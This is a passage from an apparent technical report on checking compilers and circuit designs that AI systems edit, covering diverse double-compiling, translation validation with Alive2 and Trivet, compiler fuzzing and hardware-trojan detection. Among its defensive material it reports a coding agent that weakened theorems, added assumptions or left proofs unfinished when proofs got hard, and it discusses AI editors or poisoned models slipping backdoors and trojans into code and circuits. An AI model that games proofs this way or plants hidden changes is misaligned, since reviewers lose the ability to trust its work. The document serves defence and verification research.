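Rebuilding XZ Utils from its packaged source files would have reproduced the backdoor, because part of the attack was in those files. To catch the backdoor by rebuilding, an auditor would first have had to compare the package with the public repository, which can be laborious. Li, Jiang and colleagues studied 2,984 Python packages and found that the usual method, matching version labels, failed for 15% of them. Checking the failures would have meant going through over 10.3 million recorded changes. Their own method, which matches the contents of files, cut this to under 65,000.

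Even if every Debian package were reproducible, that wouldn't rule out a trusting-trust attack. Everyone who rebuilds a package uses the compiler version specified in its build record. If that compiler's binary has been secretly altered, they will all get the same altered bytes and report a match.

### Diverse double-compiling

The way out is to bring in a second compiler. Henry Spencer, a programmer, suggested how to do this in a few sentences posted online in 1998. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked the suggestion out in full, tested it and named it diverse double-compiling (DDC). In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, and the method goes like this:

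1. Obtain the binary of the suspect compiler and the source from which it supposedly came.
2. Compile that source with a second compiler from a different origin. The result, stage one, is itself a working compiler.
3. Use stage one to compile the same source again. The result is stage two.
4. Compare stage two with the suspect binary, bit for bit.

DDC works even though different compilers produce different binaries from the same source, which people often raise as an objection. Stage one will normally look nothing like the suspect binary, because the second compiler generated its instructions. But both are supposed to be translations of the same source, so they should behave the same way. Wheeler's example is a C program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will turn it into different binaries, and both will print 4. In DDC, the program is a compiler, and its output is another binary.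 If stage one and the suspect compiler behave the same way, they must produce the same output when they compile the same source.

The method can expose something that isn't in the source, as the newline example shows. Suppose the suspect Rust compiler's binary has an 11 where the 10 should be, and an independent Rust compiler has the correct 10. The independent compiler reads the instruction to replace `\n` with `\n` and puts a 10 into stage one, which then puts a 10 into stage two. The suspect binary has an 11 in the same place, so the comparison fails.

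The method is practical because the final binary can be identical to the original, and checking whether two files are identical is trivial. Without an exact match, a tester would have to decide whether two different binaries behave the same, which no general method can do for every pair of programs. Other people had proposed using a second compiler, and some had proposed compiling twice, but the papers that Wheeler reviewed didn't mention that the final binary could exactly match the original.

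Before DDC, Wheeler recommends having the suspect compiler compile its own source to see whether it reproduces itself. An altered compiler can pass this test because it copies its alteration into the new build. The test serves as a control. If the new build doesn't match the original, the tester is missing some detail of how the original was built, and a mismatch in DDC would not be evidence of tampering.

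A trustworthy second compiler may be slow, produce slow code or support only part of the language, which would make it impractical to use for everything. None of that matters for DDC, where it has to compile just one program. Wheeler suggests that a compiler proved correct could serve as the second compiler even if it optimises too little for everyday use. More importantly, DDC forces an attacker to corrupt both compilers, while an attacker would need to corrupt only the second if it were relied on alone.

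### What has to be true for the proof to hold

Wheeler also proved that DDC works, with a computer program finding the proofs and a separate one checking them. The general version allows for a suspect compiler that some other compiler built, often an older version of itself. Write A for the suspect binary, S for its source, P for the source of the compiler that supposedly built it, and T for the second compiler. If c(x, y) is the binary that results from compiling source x with compiler y, then:

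stage one = c(P, T)

stage two = c(S, stage one)

The main theorem is that if stage two equals A, then A corresponds exactly to S, meaning that it does what S specifies and nothing else. The proof assumes that T translates P accurately, so stage one does what P specifies. It also assumes that P, properly compiled, is a compiler that translates S accurately, so stage two does what S specifies. Since A is identical to stage two, A also does what S specifies, regardless of where A really came from.

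The first assumption allows T to have many bugs, and even backdoors, as long as none of them affects the translation of this one source. T must still treat the language as P requires, including any non-standard features that P uses. The tester must also be able to trust the comparison program and the computers that run the two stages, and be confident of having the right files.

In the opposite direction, a second theorem shows that stage two will always match the suspect binary if that binary was built from the stated sources with an honest compiler. This theorem also requires that the compiler P describes give the same output every time, and that its output not depend on anything the language leaves open. A third theorem replaces the assumption that the parent compiler is honest with one that may be easier to check, that whatever compiled the parent did so accurately.

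A match is strong evidence, but a mismatch shows only that some condition has failed, and the cause may be harmless.

A match doesn't show that the source is harmless, either. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding calls to a data-collection function to the programs it compiled. Wheeler gives this as an example of what DDC wouldn't typically detect. If an AI system adds a harmful rule to a compiler's source, DDC will only confirm that the rule is in the binary. Somebody still has to read every version of the source. A compiler built from one bad version can pass hidden behaviour to later versions whose source is clean, so Wheeler advises repeating DDC for each release before anyone compiles with it.

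### Trials on four compilers

The first trial used tcc, a small C compiler, as the suspect and GCC as the second compiler. Wheeler had no reason to think tcc was corrupt, but stage two didn't match. After much work, he traced the mismatch to two causes. A bug made tcc use a six-byte form of some instructions where a three-byte form would have worked. tcc also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes and left whatever happened to be in memory in the last two. With both problems patched, the files matched exactly.

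This is partly encouraging, because DDC found a real bug that compiling the compiler with itself hadn't revealed. But an expert needed a long time to establish that both differences were harmless to users.

The second trial included a malicious compiler. Wolfgang Goerigk had written two small Lisp compilers, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. Both compiled an ordinary program correctly, and both reproduced themselves from the clean source. DDC distinguished them because stage two matched the correct binary and not the corrupted one. The differences included material about a login program, which a compiler has no reason to treat specially.

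For the third trial, Wheeler wanted to show that DDC could handle an industrial compiler, and chose GCC, with Intel's C compiler as the second compiler. Wheeler first tried to check the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution. This failed, even with help from the company behind Fedora, because nobody had recorded enough about how the binary was built. Wheeler therefore built a new binary from the source of GCC 3.0.4, an old version that Intel's compiler could process.

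Stage two still didn't match at first. GCC writes the name of a working folder into its own binary, so the folder name had to be the same in every build. GCC's build scripts also failed to rebuild one of its libraries, although the documentation implied that they would, so the supposedly finished compiler contained output from two different compilers. Once Wheeler had corrected this, every file matched.

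The trial shows that the method scales, but it provides little evidence about the GCC binaries that people were using, because Wheeler made the suspect binary specially for it. The trial also left out the assembler, the linker and the operating system. Wheeler argues that a tester can include these by counting them as part of the compiler, which would take more work but no new ideas.

Reproducible builds have since reduced obstacles like Fedora's missing records. A distribution that can rebuild over 98% of its packages exactly has the information that Wheeler lacked in 2009.

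### Starting from a seed small enough to read

DDC checks an existing compiler binary. Supporters of bootstrappable builds try to rely on as few such binaries as possible. They start from a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte, use it to build a slightly more capable tool, and repeat the process until they have built a modern compiler.

The usual starting point, hex0, does little more than turn pairs of typed digits into bytes. It takes up only a few hundred bytes, so a reader with a processor manual can work through all of it. One project, builder-hex0, has used it to build a simple operating-system kernel and then a C compiler. *A Fully Reproducible C Toolchain Rooted on POSIX Shell*, which Laurent Huberdeau published in January 2026, starts instead from the shell, the program that interprets typed commands on Unix-like systems. A shell is much bigger than hex0, but many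 independent versions exist.

The chain of tools can be long. Rust's developers build each version of the compiler with a slightly older one, so rebuilding from the beginning means compiling dozens of versions in turn, unless someone writes an independent compiler that can handle recent source. The source of every tool in the chain also needs review, because a small seed makes it hard to hide anything in the first binary, but not in the thousands of lines that follow.

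The two methods work well together. GNU Mes is a small C compiler that the Linux distribution Guix uses near the beginning of its chain. Its developers applied DDC to it on three distributions, each with a different major version of GCC, and later with tcc as well, and got identical binaries every time. As far as Wheeler knows, this was the first publicly acknowledged use of DDC on a real binary by anyone other than him.

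### Could both compilers share the flaw?

If the second compiler also had an 11 in place of the 10, stage two would contain an 11 too, and DDC would report a match. This is the obvious objection to the method, and some evidence supports it. In an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, different people wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

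Wheeler accepts that two compilers could accidentally mistranslate the same source in the same way, and that DDC would miss the error. But there are far fewer chances for this than in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where the programs ran on a million inputs, because only one pair of sources matters in DDC. Established compilers have also passed large test suites, usually including their own source. Most importantly, DDC is meant to catch deliberate attacks. An alteration that recognises particular programs and copies itself into new compilers takes skilled work, so nobody is going to produce the same one twice by accident.

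An attacker could deliberately corrupt both compilers in the same way. Wheeler argues that the defender, unusually, has the advantage, because the attacker must corrupt every compiler that might serve as the second one, with exactly the same effect, before knowing which one the defender will pick. The defender can use several compilers, choose them after the attack, or write a simple one and keep it secret.

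This is a good reply if the compilers are diverse, but in practice they may not be. Three of the GNU Mes checks used versions of GCC, on systems that share the Linux kernel and the same basic C library. Wheeler says these checks therefore add only limited confidence. An attacker who had corrupted a shared component might have affected all three. If a language has only one working compiler, the defender has to write a second one before using DDC.

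The processor is another component that both compilers may share. Wheeler suggests running the stages on different kinds of machine, which is possible because the second compiler doesn't need to run on the same processor as the suspect. He also suggests building the checking computer from a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit the user sets after buying it, so the manufacturer knows less about what the circuit will be used for. Gabriel Somlo has built such a computer, which runs Linux. In 2020, it ran at about 65 megahertz, dozens of times slower than an ordinary PC but usable with patience.

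In principle, DDC could also check hardware, by producing a chip's design through two independent sets of tools and comparing the results. Wheeler considers this much harder. Files can be compared exactly, but real chips always have small physical defects, and it isn't clear which differences should count. Manufacturers also make layout adjustments that their contracts forbid the designers to see, so the designers may not know what their chip should look like. Each chip would also need its own test, even if another from the same factory had passed.

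## Proving that a compiler step preserved meaning

An auditor checking a compiler optimisation, or an AI system's edit to the IR, needs to know whether the new version still does the same job as the old one. Rebuilding can't show this, because the two versions are supposed to differ. For small pieces of IR, a computer can often prove that both versions do the same job for every possible input.

### When a different program is still correct

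Requiring the old and new versions of a program to give the same output for every input is too strict for compilers, because programming languages leave some behaviour undefined and optimisers rely on that freedom. LLVM has two main kinds of undefined behaviour. After immediate undefined behaviour, such as a division by zero, the program may do anything. A milder fault, such as an overflow in an addition marked `nsw`, produces poison, a marker for a meaningless result. Arithmetic on poison gives more poison, and a branch that depends on it triggers immediate undefined behaviour.

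The requirement that compilers can meet is refinement: the new version may do only what the old version already allowed. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define it for a single function with three rules, which must hold for every input:

- If the old function triggers immediate undefined behaviour, the new one may do anything.
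- If the old function returns poison, the new one may return poison or any value, but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.
- If the old function returns an ordinary value, the new one must return the same value and must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.

Suppose a program computes `x + 1 > x`, where `x` is an 8-bit signed number from −128 to 127, and the optimiser replaces the expression with `true`. This is correct for the 255 values below 127, but at 127 it depends on how the addition handles overflow. If addition wraps around, 127 + 1 gives −128, so the original comparison is false and the replacement is wrong. If the IR marks the addition `nsw`, 127 + 1 gives poison, so the comparison is poison too, and the new program may return anything, including true.

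The same replacement is therefore a mistake in one program and a legitimate optimisation in another that differs only by a flag, so changes to flags need checking too. Deleting `nsw` is always safe because it only makes the program more definite. Adding it to a sum that can overflow breaks the third rule, because overflow then produces poison instead of an ordinary value. If an AI system adds the flag in one edit and relies on it in the next, the mistake is in the first edit, even though that edit seems to leave the arithmetic unchanged.

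Refinement works in only one direction. Lopes and Regehr's *Alive2 Part 1* gives the example of a function that divides `x` by `y`, and a new version that does the same but returns 8888 when `y` is zero. The new version refines the old one, in which division by zero was undefined. Changing the new version back to the old one would be an error, because it would replace a defined result with undefined behaviour.

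### How Alive2 checks one step

LLVM has millions of lines of code, too many to prove correct. Translation validation checks only what the compiler did on one occasion. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, describe a free tool that takes a function in LLVM IR before and after an optimisation and tries to prove that the new version refines the old. For the example above, the two versions look like this:

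```
define i1 @src(i8 %x) {
  %y = add nsw i8 %x, 1
  %r = icmp sgt i8 %y, %x
  ret i1 %r
}

define i1 @tgt(i8 %x) {
  ret i1 true
}
```

The old version, `src`, adds 1 to an 8-bit number and tests whether the result is greater than the original. The new version, `tgt`, always returns true.

Alive2 translates both functions into logic. It represents each intermediate result by two formulas, one for the value and one for whether that value is poison. Here, `%y` has the value x + 1 and is poison if x = 127. The result `%r` has the value "x + 1 > x" and is poison in the same case. The new function's result is always true and never poison. (If `x` itself is poison, the old result is poison and the new one is automatically acceptable.)

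Alive2 then looks for a violation by passing the formulas to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exist. In effect, the solver checks whether any x satisfies both x ≠ 127 and x + 1 ≤ x. None does, which proves the optimisation correct. Without the `nsw` flag, the condition x ≠ 127 disappears, and the solver returns x = 127 as a counterexample. For real functions, Alive2 splits the check into smaller ones covering undefined behaviour, poison, returned values and the contents of memory.

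Lopes, Lee and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite, whose tests normally pass. It found 121 violations, 15 of which came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail. The researchers reported 47 new bugs. By publication, 28 had fixes, seven written by the researchers and the rest by LLVM's developers. The suite had missed these bugs because many of its tests check only for a particular instruction in the output, whereas Alive2 covers every input.

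One bug was in an optimisation that adds four 8-bit numbers faster by adding them in pairs. When the numbers are 100, −100, 100 and −100, adding from left to right never takes the running total above 100, but the faster version added the first number to the third, which gives 200 and overflows. Because the additions were marked `nsw` (no signed wrap), the overflow turned a correct answer of 0 into poison. The fix was to drop the flag.

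Other bugs came from disagreement about what the IR means. LLVM's manual was unclear about how `select`, an instruction that chooses between two values, should treat poison. At least five interpretations were possible, and different parts of the compiler used several of them. A proof of refinement is only as reliable as the language definition and the solver it depends on. The researchers found six bugs in their solver that could make it give wrong answers.

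### Where Alive2 stops

Alive2 copies out the body of a loop a fixed number of times and checks only those repetitions, so it misses any fault that first appears in a later one. The researchers tested the tool on 36 LLVM bugs that other people had reported, and it missed seven. One involved an infinite loop, and another involved a loop that needed about 65,000 repetitions. It missed the other five because it assumed that a called function never changes certain local variables.

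Solvers also run out of time. They typically turn arithmetic into formulas about single bits, and multiplication and division produce very large formulas. Dividing one unsigned integer by another and multiplying the result by the divisor can never give more than the original number, but Liao and colleagues found that Alive2 couldn't prove this for 32-bit numbers in two hours. More time doesn't help much. In the 2021 tests on real programs, raising the limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%.

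Those tests included the database SQLite, which has 141,000 lines of code. Alive2 examined about 12,200 pairs of functions, each pair being a function before and after LLVM changed it while compiling SQLite. It proved 2,314 correct, or 19%, and found 38 violations. It ran out of time on 2,102 pairs and out of memory on 100. Another 7,543 used at least one feature it didn't support, such as function pointers. Alive2 also couldn't check optimisations that span more than one function. It has probably improved since then, but these results show that a useful prover can leave much of an ordinary program unchecked.

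Alive2 also compares IR only with IR. It doesn't check the translation from source to IR or from IR to binary, so it would miss a compiler backdoor that acts at either stage.

### Proofs written by a language model

A person can often use algebra to prove what a solver can't settle bit by bit. Proof assistants such as Lean let people write such proofs in a form that a small program, the kernel, can check step by step. Until recently, writing these proofs took too much labour to be practical for everyday compiler work. Trivet, which Liao and colleagues presented in September 2026, uses a language model, GPT-5.5, to write them.

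Trivet tries to prove and disprove each optimisation at the same time. For the proof, a conventional program writes the theorem in Lean and splits it into cases by where undefined behaviour could arise. In the `x + 1 > x` example, one case is that the addition overflows. The old result is then poison, so Trivet can prove that case without the model. In the remaining case, the model has to prove that x + 1 is greater than x. For the disproof, the model only has to suggest an input, such as x = 127 when there is no `nsw` flag, and Lean checks whether that input is a counterexample.

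Trivet doesn't require the model to be trustworthy. It accepts a proof only if the kernel approves it, it has no unfinished parts or unusual assumptions, and the model hasn't altered the theorem or the two functions. An unreliable or malicious model could fail to find a proof, but it shouldn't be able to get a false one accepted, as long as the kernel and the conventional program that writes the theorem are sound. Trivet also relies on a Lean definition of LLVM IR, which the researchers had to extend.

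The test used 148 optimisations derived from the LLVM project, half correct and half incorrect. Some apply to numbers of one fixed width, such as 32 bits, while others apply to numbers of every permitted width, and Alive2 can't handle this second kind.

| Optimisations | Trivet solved | Alive2 solved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, fixed width, no loop | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Incorrect, fixed width, no loop | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
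| Correct, any width, no loop | 30 of 30 | not supported |
| Incorrect, any width, no loop | 30 of 30 | not supported |
| Correct, with a loop | 14 of 14 | not compared |
| Incorrect, with a loop | 13 of 14 | not compared |

The researchers chose half of the fixed-width cases because Alive2 couldn't solve them in ten seconds, which biases the comparison against it. On the 15 easier correct cases, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet typically took nearly eight minutes. It makes sense to try Alive2 first and use the language model for the cases it can't solve.

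Trivet's one failure involved a loop that starts from zero and adds `x` to a total `n` times. The optimisation replaced the loop with `x × n`. The two differ when `n` is 0 and `x` is poison, because the loop never uses `x` and returns 0, whereas the multiplication returns poison. The model didn't find this counterexample in its five attempts. Trivet correctly left the case unresolved instead of accepting the optimisation.

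Much of the success comes from the conventional part of the system. Without the prepared cases, the same model proved 47 of the 60 correct loop-free optimisations at an average cost of $13.23 each, compared with $1.47 each for the same 47 when it had the cases. Even at the lower price, checking all 12,200 changes to SQLite would cost about $18,000, if Trivet could handle them.

Trivet supports only integer instructions, not memory operations or floating-point arithmetic, and it handles only simple loops that the optimisation removes entirely. It can't yet handle most of the GPU kernels that AI systems have been rewriting, because they consist largely of loops that do floating-point arithmetic on data in memory. For now, these proofs are least available for the low-level code that AI systems are best known for changing.

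### Letting a model choose only among sound rewrites

A rewrite system can also prevent the model from making an unsound change, because it allows only rules that people have already established as correct, such as replacing a·c + b·c with (a + b)·c. Any chain of these rules gives a correct result, so the model only needs to choose which rule to apply next.

*Equality Saturation Guided by Large Language Models* (Peng, Ji and Xiong, 2025) describes LGuess, a prototype built on this principle. A conventional program applies the rules in every possible way, up to a time limit, and stores the results in an e-graph, a compact structure that can hold an enormous number of equivalent expressions. The language model compares a few of these expressions and picks the one that looks closest to the goal, but it never writes a step of the derivation. The program then starts again from the chosen expression.

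Peng and colleagues have tested LGuess on factoring polynomials, but not yet on a compiler. One example is turning x·x + x·y + x·z + y·z into (x + y)·(x + z), which needs one multiplication instead of four. LGuess solved 255 of 320 problems. The rewrite program without a model solved 204, and GPT-4o solved three when it had to write out the whole chain of rules. GPT-4o often skipped steps or used rules that weren't available. Newer models would probably do better, but any mistakes in their chains would still need to be caught.

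A poor choice by the model can waste time or produce slow code, but it can't change the program's result. However, the model can't use ideas that the rules don't cover. The rules and their conditions must also be correct. A rule that always replaced `x + 1 > x` with true would put the same error into every program where addition wraps.

### Proving the compiler once

Translation validation has to be repeated for every change. The alternative is to prove once that a compiler translates every program correctly. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler written and verified with the Coq proof assistant. Its proof establishes, roughly, that any assembly code it produces refines the source program. According to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, engineers have used CompCert for flight control software. The original version had about 35,000 lines of Coq, of which 13% did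 the compiling and the rest were specifications and proofs.

The theorem covers only part of what happens between the source file and the binary. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the bugs found in CompCert and reports none in the compiler's verified parts. Most of the bugs were in the last stage, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. Two were in rarely used corners of the front end, and a few were in the description of what processor instructions do.

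Coq exports CompCert to another language, OCaml, whose ordinary compiler then produces the binary, so the proof doesn't cover that binary. CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the language ML, closes this gap. Its developers had the compiler compile itself inside a proof assistant, so their theorem applies to the compiler's own machine code. This addresses the trusting-trust problem with a proof about the binary, whereas diverse double-compiling compares the binary with another one. However, the proof assistant is also a compiled program, so users still have to trust it.

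AI systems have now made verified compilers much quicker to write. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Rinard supervised Claude Code as it produced a compiler for a small new language, and all its proofs, in 34 days. The compiler combines the two approaches. Lean proofs cover the basic translation once and for all. Each optimisation must supply a certificate for every run, and a proven-correct checker discards the optimisation if the certificate fails. Developers can therefore change the optimisations without redoing the proofs, and a faulty one can only make the code slower. Rinard didn't read the verified code or the proofs.

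Two of Rinard's observations show that a reviewer still has to read the formal model and the theorem, including its assumptions. Axon once stored values in a register that Apple's operating system reserves. A test caught the error, but a proof could easily have missed it, because the formal model described the processor and not the operating system. When a proof became difficult, the agent sometimes weakened the theorem, added assumptions or left part of the proof unfinished, with an explanation of why this was acceptable. A proof checker rejects an incomplete proof if the user forbids gaps, but it accepts a correct proof of a weaker theorem.

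A verified compiler's correctness theorem covers only the compiler's own output, so it doesn't help when an AI system edits the IR or the binary directly. Translation validation suits direct edits better because each edit needs its own proof.

### What random testing found

Random testing for compiler bugs takes less work than proof. A program generates random source code, two compilers translate it, and the tester runs both compiled programs. If their outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. The generator must avoid undefined behaviour, because two correct compilers may handle it differently.

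Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), spent three years testing compilers with a program generator called Csmith and reported more than 325 unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Csmith found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert, according to *QED at Large*. This is good evidence that the proofs are worth having. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) reports that another testing method had also found no bugs in those verified parts.

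Established compilers still have bugs. *Discovering 100+ Compiler Defects in 72 Hours* (2026) used a language model to help generate test programs and found 106 bugs in GCC and LLVM in three days, 76 of which developers have confirmed. GPU compilers may be worse. SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a search, with help from Codex and Claude, for errors in ptxas, the NVIDIA tool that produces the final machine code for its GPUs. Such errors can make even a correct kernel go wrong. In three days, the search found 40 programs that ptxas translated wrongly, and about 80 a week later, though some probably share a cause.

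The C compiler that Carlini's 16 agents wrote had done very well on standard test suites. But Regehr (2026), who helped create the program generator Csmith and the newer YARPGen, cites a trial in which the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and five of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr then ran YARPGen repeatedly and had another AI system, Codex, fix each error. After 11 fixes, tests with about 200,000 new programs from each generator found no more mistranslations.

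The errors were elementary and look like the mistakes of someone who hasn't read the C standard closely, but the test suites that guided the agents hadn't exposed them. In one case, the compiler assumed that every unsigned 32-bit number fits in a signed 32-bit number, which is false for the upper half of the unsigned range. Regehr doesn't think random testing ever found a bug like this in GCC, where most errors are in the far more complicated optimiser.

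If the repaired compiler still mistranslated one Csmith program in 67,000, a test of 200,000 such programs would miss the fault only about 5% of the time. That figure applies only to programs like Csmith's. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that a generator eventually stops finding bugs, even though some remain, because it never exercises some parts of the compiler. After Csmith seemed to have stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods found many more. Testing any number of random programs that look nothing like a login program would not reveal a backdoor that acts only when it recognises one.

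### When results are only approximately equal

The third rule of refinement requires the new program to return the same value. Compilers for machine-learning models routinely break this rule on purpose. They merge and reorder calculations to save time, which changes the rounding, as it does in an optimised kernel. For example, a compiler may replace (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are equal in algebra, but a computer may get different final digits. Because of such differences, a strict equivalence check would reject nearly every useful optimisation.

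*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three standards for judging whether a compiler preserved the meaning of a model that sorts inputs into categories. The strictest requires the compiled model to give every category the same score as the original model does, on every input. A weaker one requires only that both models choose the same category on every input. In practice, people settle for the same choice on a sample of inputs. The researchers tested three compilers with three models, on a CPU and on a GPU. The scores always differed, by less than one part in a million, but the chosen categories matched on all 100 sampled inputs.

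A tiny difference between the outputs of the original and compiled models can change the decision when the two leading categories are almost tied. The researchers tested this by compiling 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public collection. Nobody had tampered with the models or the compiler. For 31 of the models, the researchers found a pattern of pixels that made the compiled version assign a different category from the original in at least 80% of trials.

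The researchers searched for these patterns deliberately, and ordinary photographs rarely produce such close ties, so the 31% figure is not the share of models that misbehave in normal use. But the result shows that tests of the original model don't fully apply to the compiled one, and that agreement on 100 inputs is weak evidence of agreement on all inputs. Chen and colleagues add that existing proof tools for these compilers mainly check for logical errors, and that rounding differences can arise without a logical error.

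*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces proof with a statistical guarantee. It runs the original and compiled models on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and counts how often they disagree. It accepts the compiled model near that input if it can show, with a set limit on the risk of error, that the two models disagree less than once in a thousand times. If the evidence is too weak, it gives no verdict. In 840 checks on two compilers, it accepted 817, rejected four and left 19 undecided.

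Such sampling can reveal faults that ordinary tests barely detect. When the researchers altered one layer of a model by 20%, only one of 1,000 ordinary test predictions changed, but the method rejected the compiled model near 16 of 30 inputs. A 2% alteration changed no test predictions and stayed within the method's limit. The advantage was smaller on two real compiler bugs, because ordinary testing would have exposed both. One bug severely affected only some inputs, so the method accepted the faulty version near three of the 30 inputs it checked.

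The guarantee covers only the kind of noise that the tester chose, so it suits accidental errors better than sabotage.

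## Hardware trojans in circuit descriptions

A circuit can hide unwanted behaviour just as a compiler can, and nobody can rewire a chip that has left the factory. Researchers have published a great deal about hardware trojans, which are deliberate hidden changes to circuits. Almost all of their experiments use trojans they built themselves, which is a reason for caution about the results.

### Trigger and payload

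Most hardware trojans have a trigger, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which does the harm when that condition occurs. For example, a trojan in the four-bit Cornell adder might return 0 for 9 + 6 and the correct sum for the other 255 input pairs. The gates that detect the pair 9 and 6 are the trigger, and the gates that replace the sum with 0 are the payload.

Shakya, He and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits*, classify trojans by several properties, including these:

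| Property | Categories |
|---|---|
| Stage of insertion | Specification, design, fabrication, testing, or assembly and packaging |
| Activation | Always on; triggered from inside, by time or a physical condition; triggered from outside, by a user's input or another component |
| Effect | Changes what the circuit computes, degrades its performance, leaks information, or stops it working |

The adder's trojan would count as a design-stage change, triggered by a user's input, that alters what the circuit computes. A trojan with a time-based trigger needs no input from its maker. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023), a survey, describes a "time bomb" that counts up and acts when it reaches a set number, which may be long after testing ends.

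### Who could insert one

Chip companies buy many of their circuit blocks, known as IP cores, from outside vendors. They combine these with their own work and often send the layout to another company's factory. A vendor could put a trojan in the core it sells, and a factory could add one by changing the layout. Shakya and colleagues see two possible sources of trojans inside the chip company, a dishonest employee and an untrustworthy design tool.

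Engineers routinely accept the output of an AI system that edits RTL or netlists, as they do with a design tool. But the system can also read the specification and make a one-off change for a particular purpose, as an employee can. The chip company may not own the system. If a vendor uses one to edit a core, the core's buyer may never find out.

According to Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, a human attacker would need to be a highly skilled engineer who could imitate the original design's coding style and get the change past version control, automatic tests and code review. An AI editor already submits its ordinary work through those steps, so it could submit a harmful edit the same way. Language models also have the technical skill to insert trojans. To create training data for a detector, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanLoC*, had GPT-4.1 add trojans to about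 4,000 clean designs, producing more than 16,000 altered versions.

A backdoor may get into a circuit without the AI model's developer or user intending it. The survey *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025) reports that an outsider who tampers with a model's training data can cause the model to write backdoors into circuits, and that research on defences lags behind research on such attacks.

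### Why ordinary tests miss them

Suppose a trojan acts only when one particular 64-bit value arrives. A random test supplies that value with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so triggering the trojan takes 2⁶⁴ tests on average, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests a second, the expected wait is about 585 years, and a year of testing would have roughly a 0.2% chance of triggering it.

Trigger probabilities vary enormously among real examples. Shakya and colleagues give them for some trojans in Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits that researchers use to test detectors. The waiting times below are calculated from those probabilities, again assuming a billion random tests a second.

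| Host circuit | Chance of triggering per test | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Serial port, version 1 | 1.59 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.006 seconds |
| Serial port, version 2 | 8.47 × 10⁻¹¹ | 12 seconds |
| Ethernet controller | 6.43 × 10⁻²³ | About 490,000 years |

A billion tests a second is a generous assumption for a circuit that exists only as a description, because simulators are much slower than chips. At 1,000 tests a second, the same tests would take more than four months instead of 12 seconds.

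Factory tests don't reliably detect hardware trojans either. Engineers design them to find manufacturing defects, which follow known patterns such as a wire stuck at 0. A trojan's maker chooses where to put it and when it acts, and Shakya and colleagues argue that this intention can't be modeled the way defects can.

Testers can improve their chances of activating a trojan by targeting parts of the circuit that rarely change value. *AdaTest* (2022) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning to choose new tests. Such methods help with moderately rare triggers, but Shakya and colleagues warn that they become inaccurate for extremely rare ones because modern circuits have so many possible states.

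### Looking for logic that tests never use

If a payload stays idle throughout the test suite, its idleness is a clue that it is there. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) describes BlueChip, a defence based on this idea. According to a grant summary on Grantome, the basic method takes the circuit's HDL source and a record of its internal activity during the designers' tests.

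The program looks for logic that never affected a result during testing. In the altered adder, the correct sum passes through the payload on its way to the output. Unless a test adds 9 and 6, the sum comes out unchanged, as it would from a plain wire, so the program lists the payload as suspicious. BlueChip then replaces the suspicious logic with a circuit that hands the work to software if the missing logic is ever needed. BlueChip stopped every attack the researchers tried, with little loss of speed.

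The list can also include legitimate logic, since test suites seldom exercise every error handler and unusual case. A more thorough test suite shortens the list, but the tests need to come from a source other than the AI system that edits the circuit.

### Structural analysis

Other detectors don't need tests. FANCI ("functional analysis for nearly-unused circuit identification") takes a circuit description and estimates how often each input of a piece of logic affects its output. In an adder, changing the lowest bit of one input always changes the lowest bit of the sum, but in a circuit that recognises one 64-bit value, changing a single bit matters only if the other 63 already match, which happens in one of 2⁶³ cases. FANCI flags wires with so little influence, and an engineer then has to find out what they are for.

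Shakya and colleagues describe a simpler score for RTL that measures how rare the conditions for running a statement are. A statement that runs for only one of a signal's 64 possible values scores 64. The highest score was 64 in one standard benchmark circuit and about 440,000 in a larger one. Neither is a trojan benchmark, so a high score is a reason to read the statement but is not evidence of a trojan.

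FANCI and a related detector, VeriTrust, caught all the Trust-Hub trojans in early trials, but later trojans evaded both, according to *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* (2016).

Many newer detectors learn from netlists in which somebody has labelled every gate as legitimate or part of a trojan. A program describes each gate by a few numbers, such as how many signals feed into the logic behind it and how far it is from the nearest register. A classifier learns which combinations of these numbers are typical of trojans, then flags suspicious gates in other netlists.

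Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026), in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, tested this approach on 11,392 gates, 72 of which belonged to trojans. Their best-balanced classifier found 50 of the 72 and wrongly flagged 54 normal gates. An older method that they rebuilt for comparison found 51 but wrongly flagged 399. The newer classifier raised far fewer false alarms, but at its error rate, a circuit of a million gates would still produce about 4,700.

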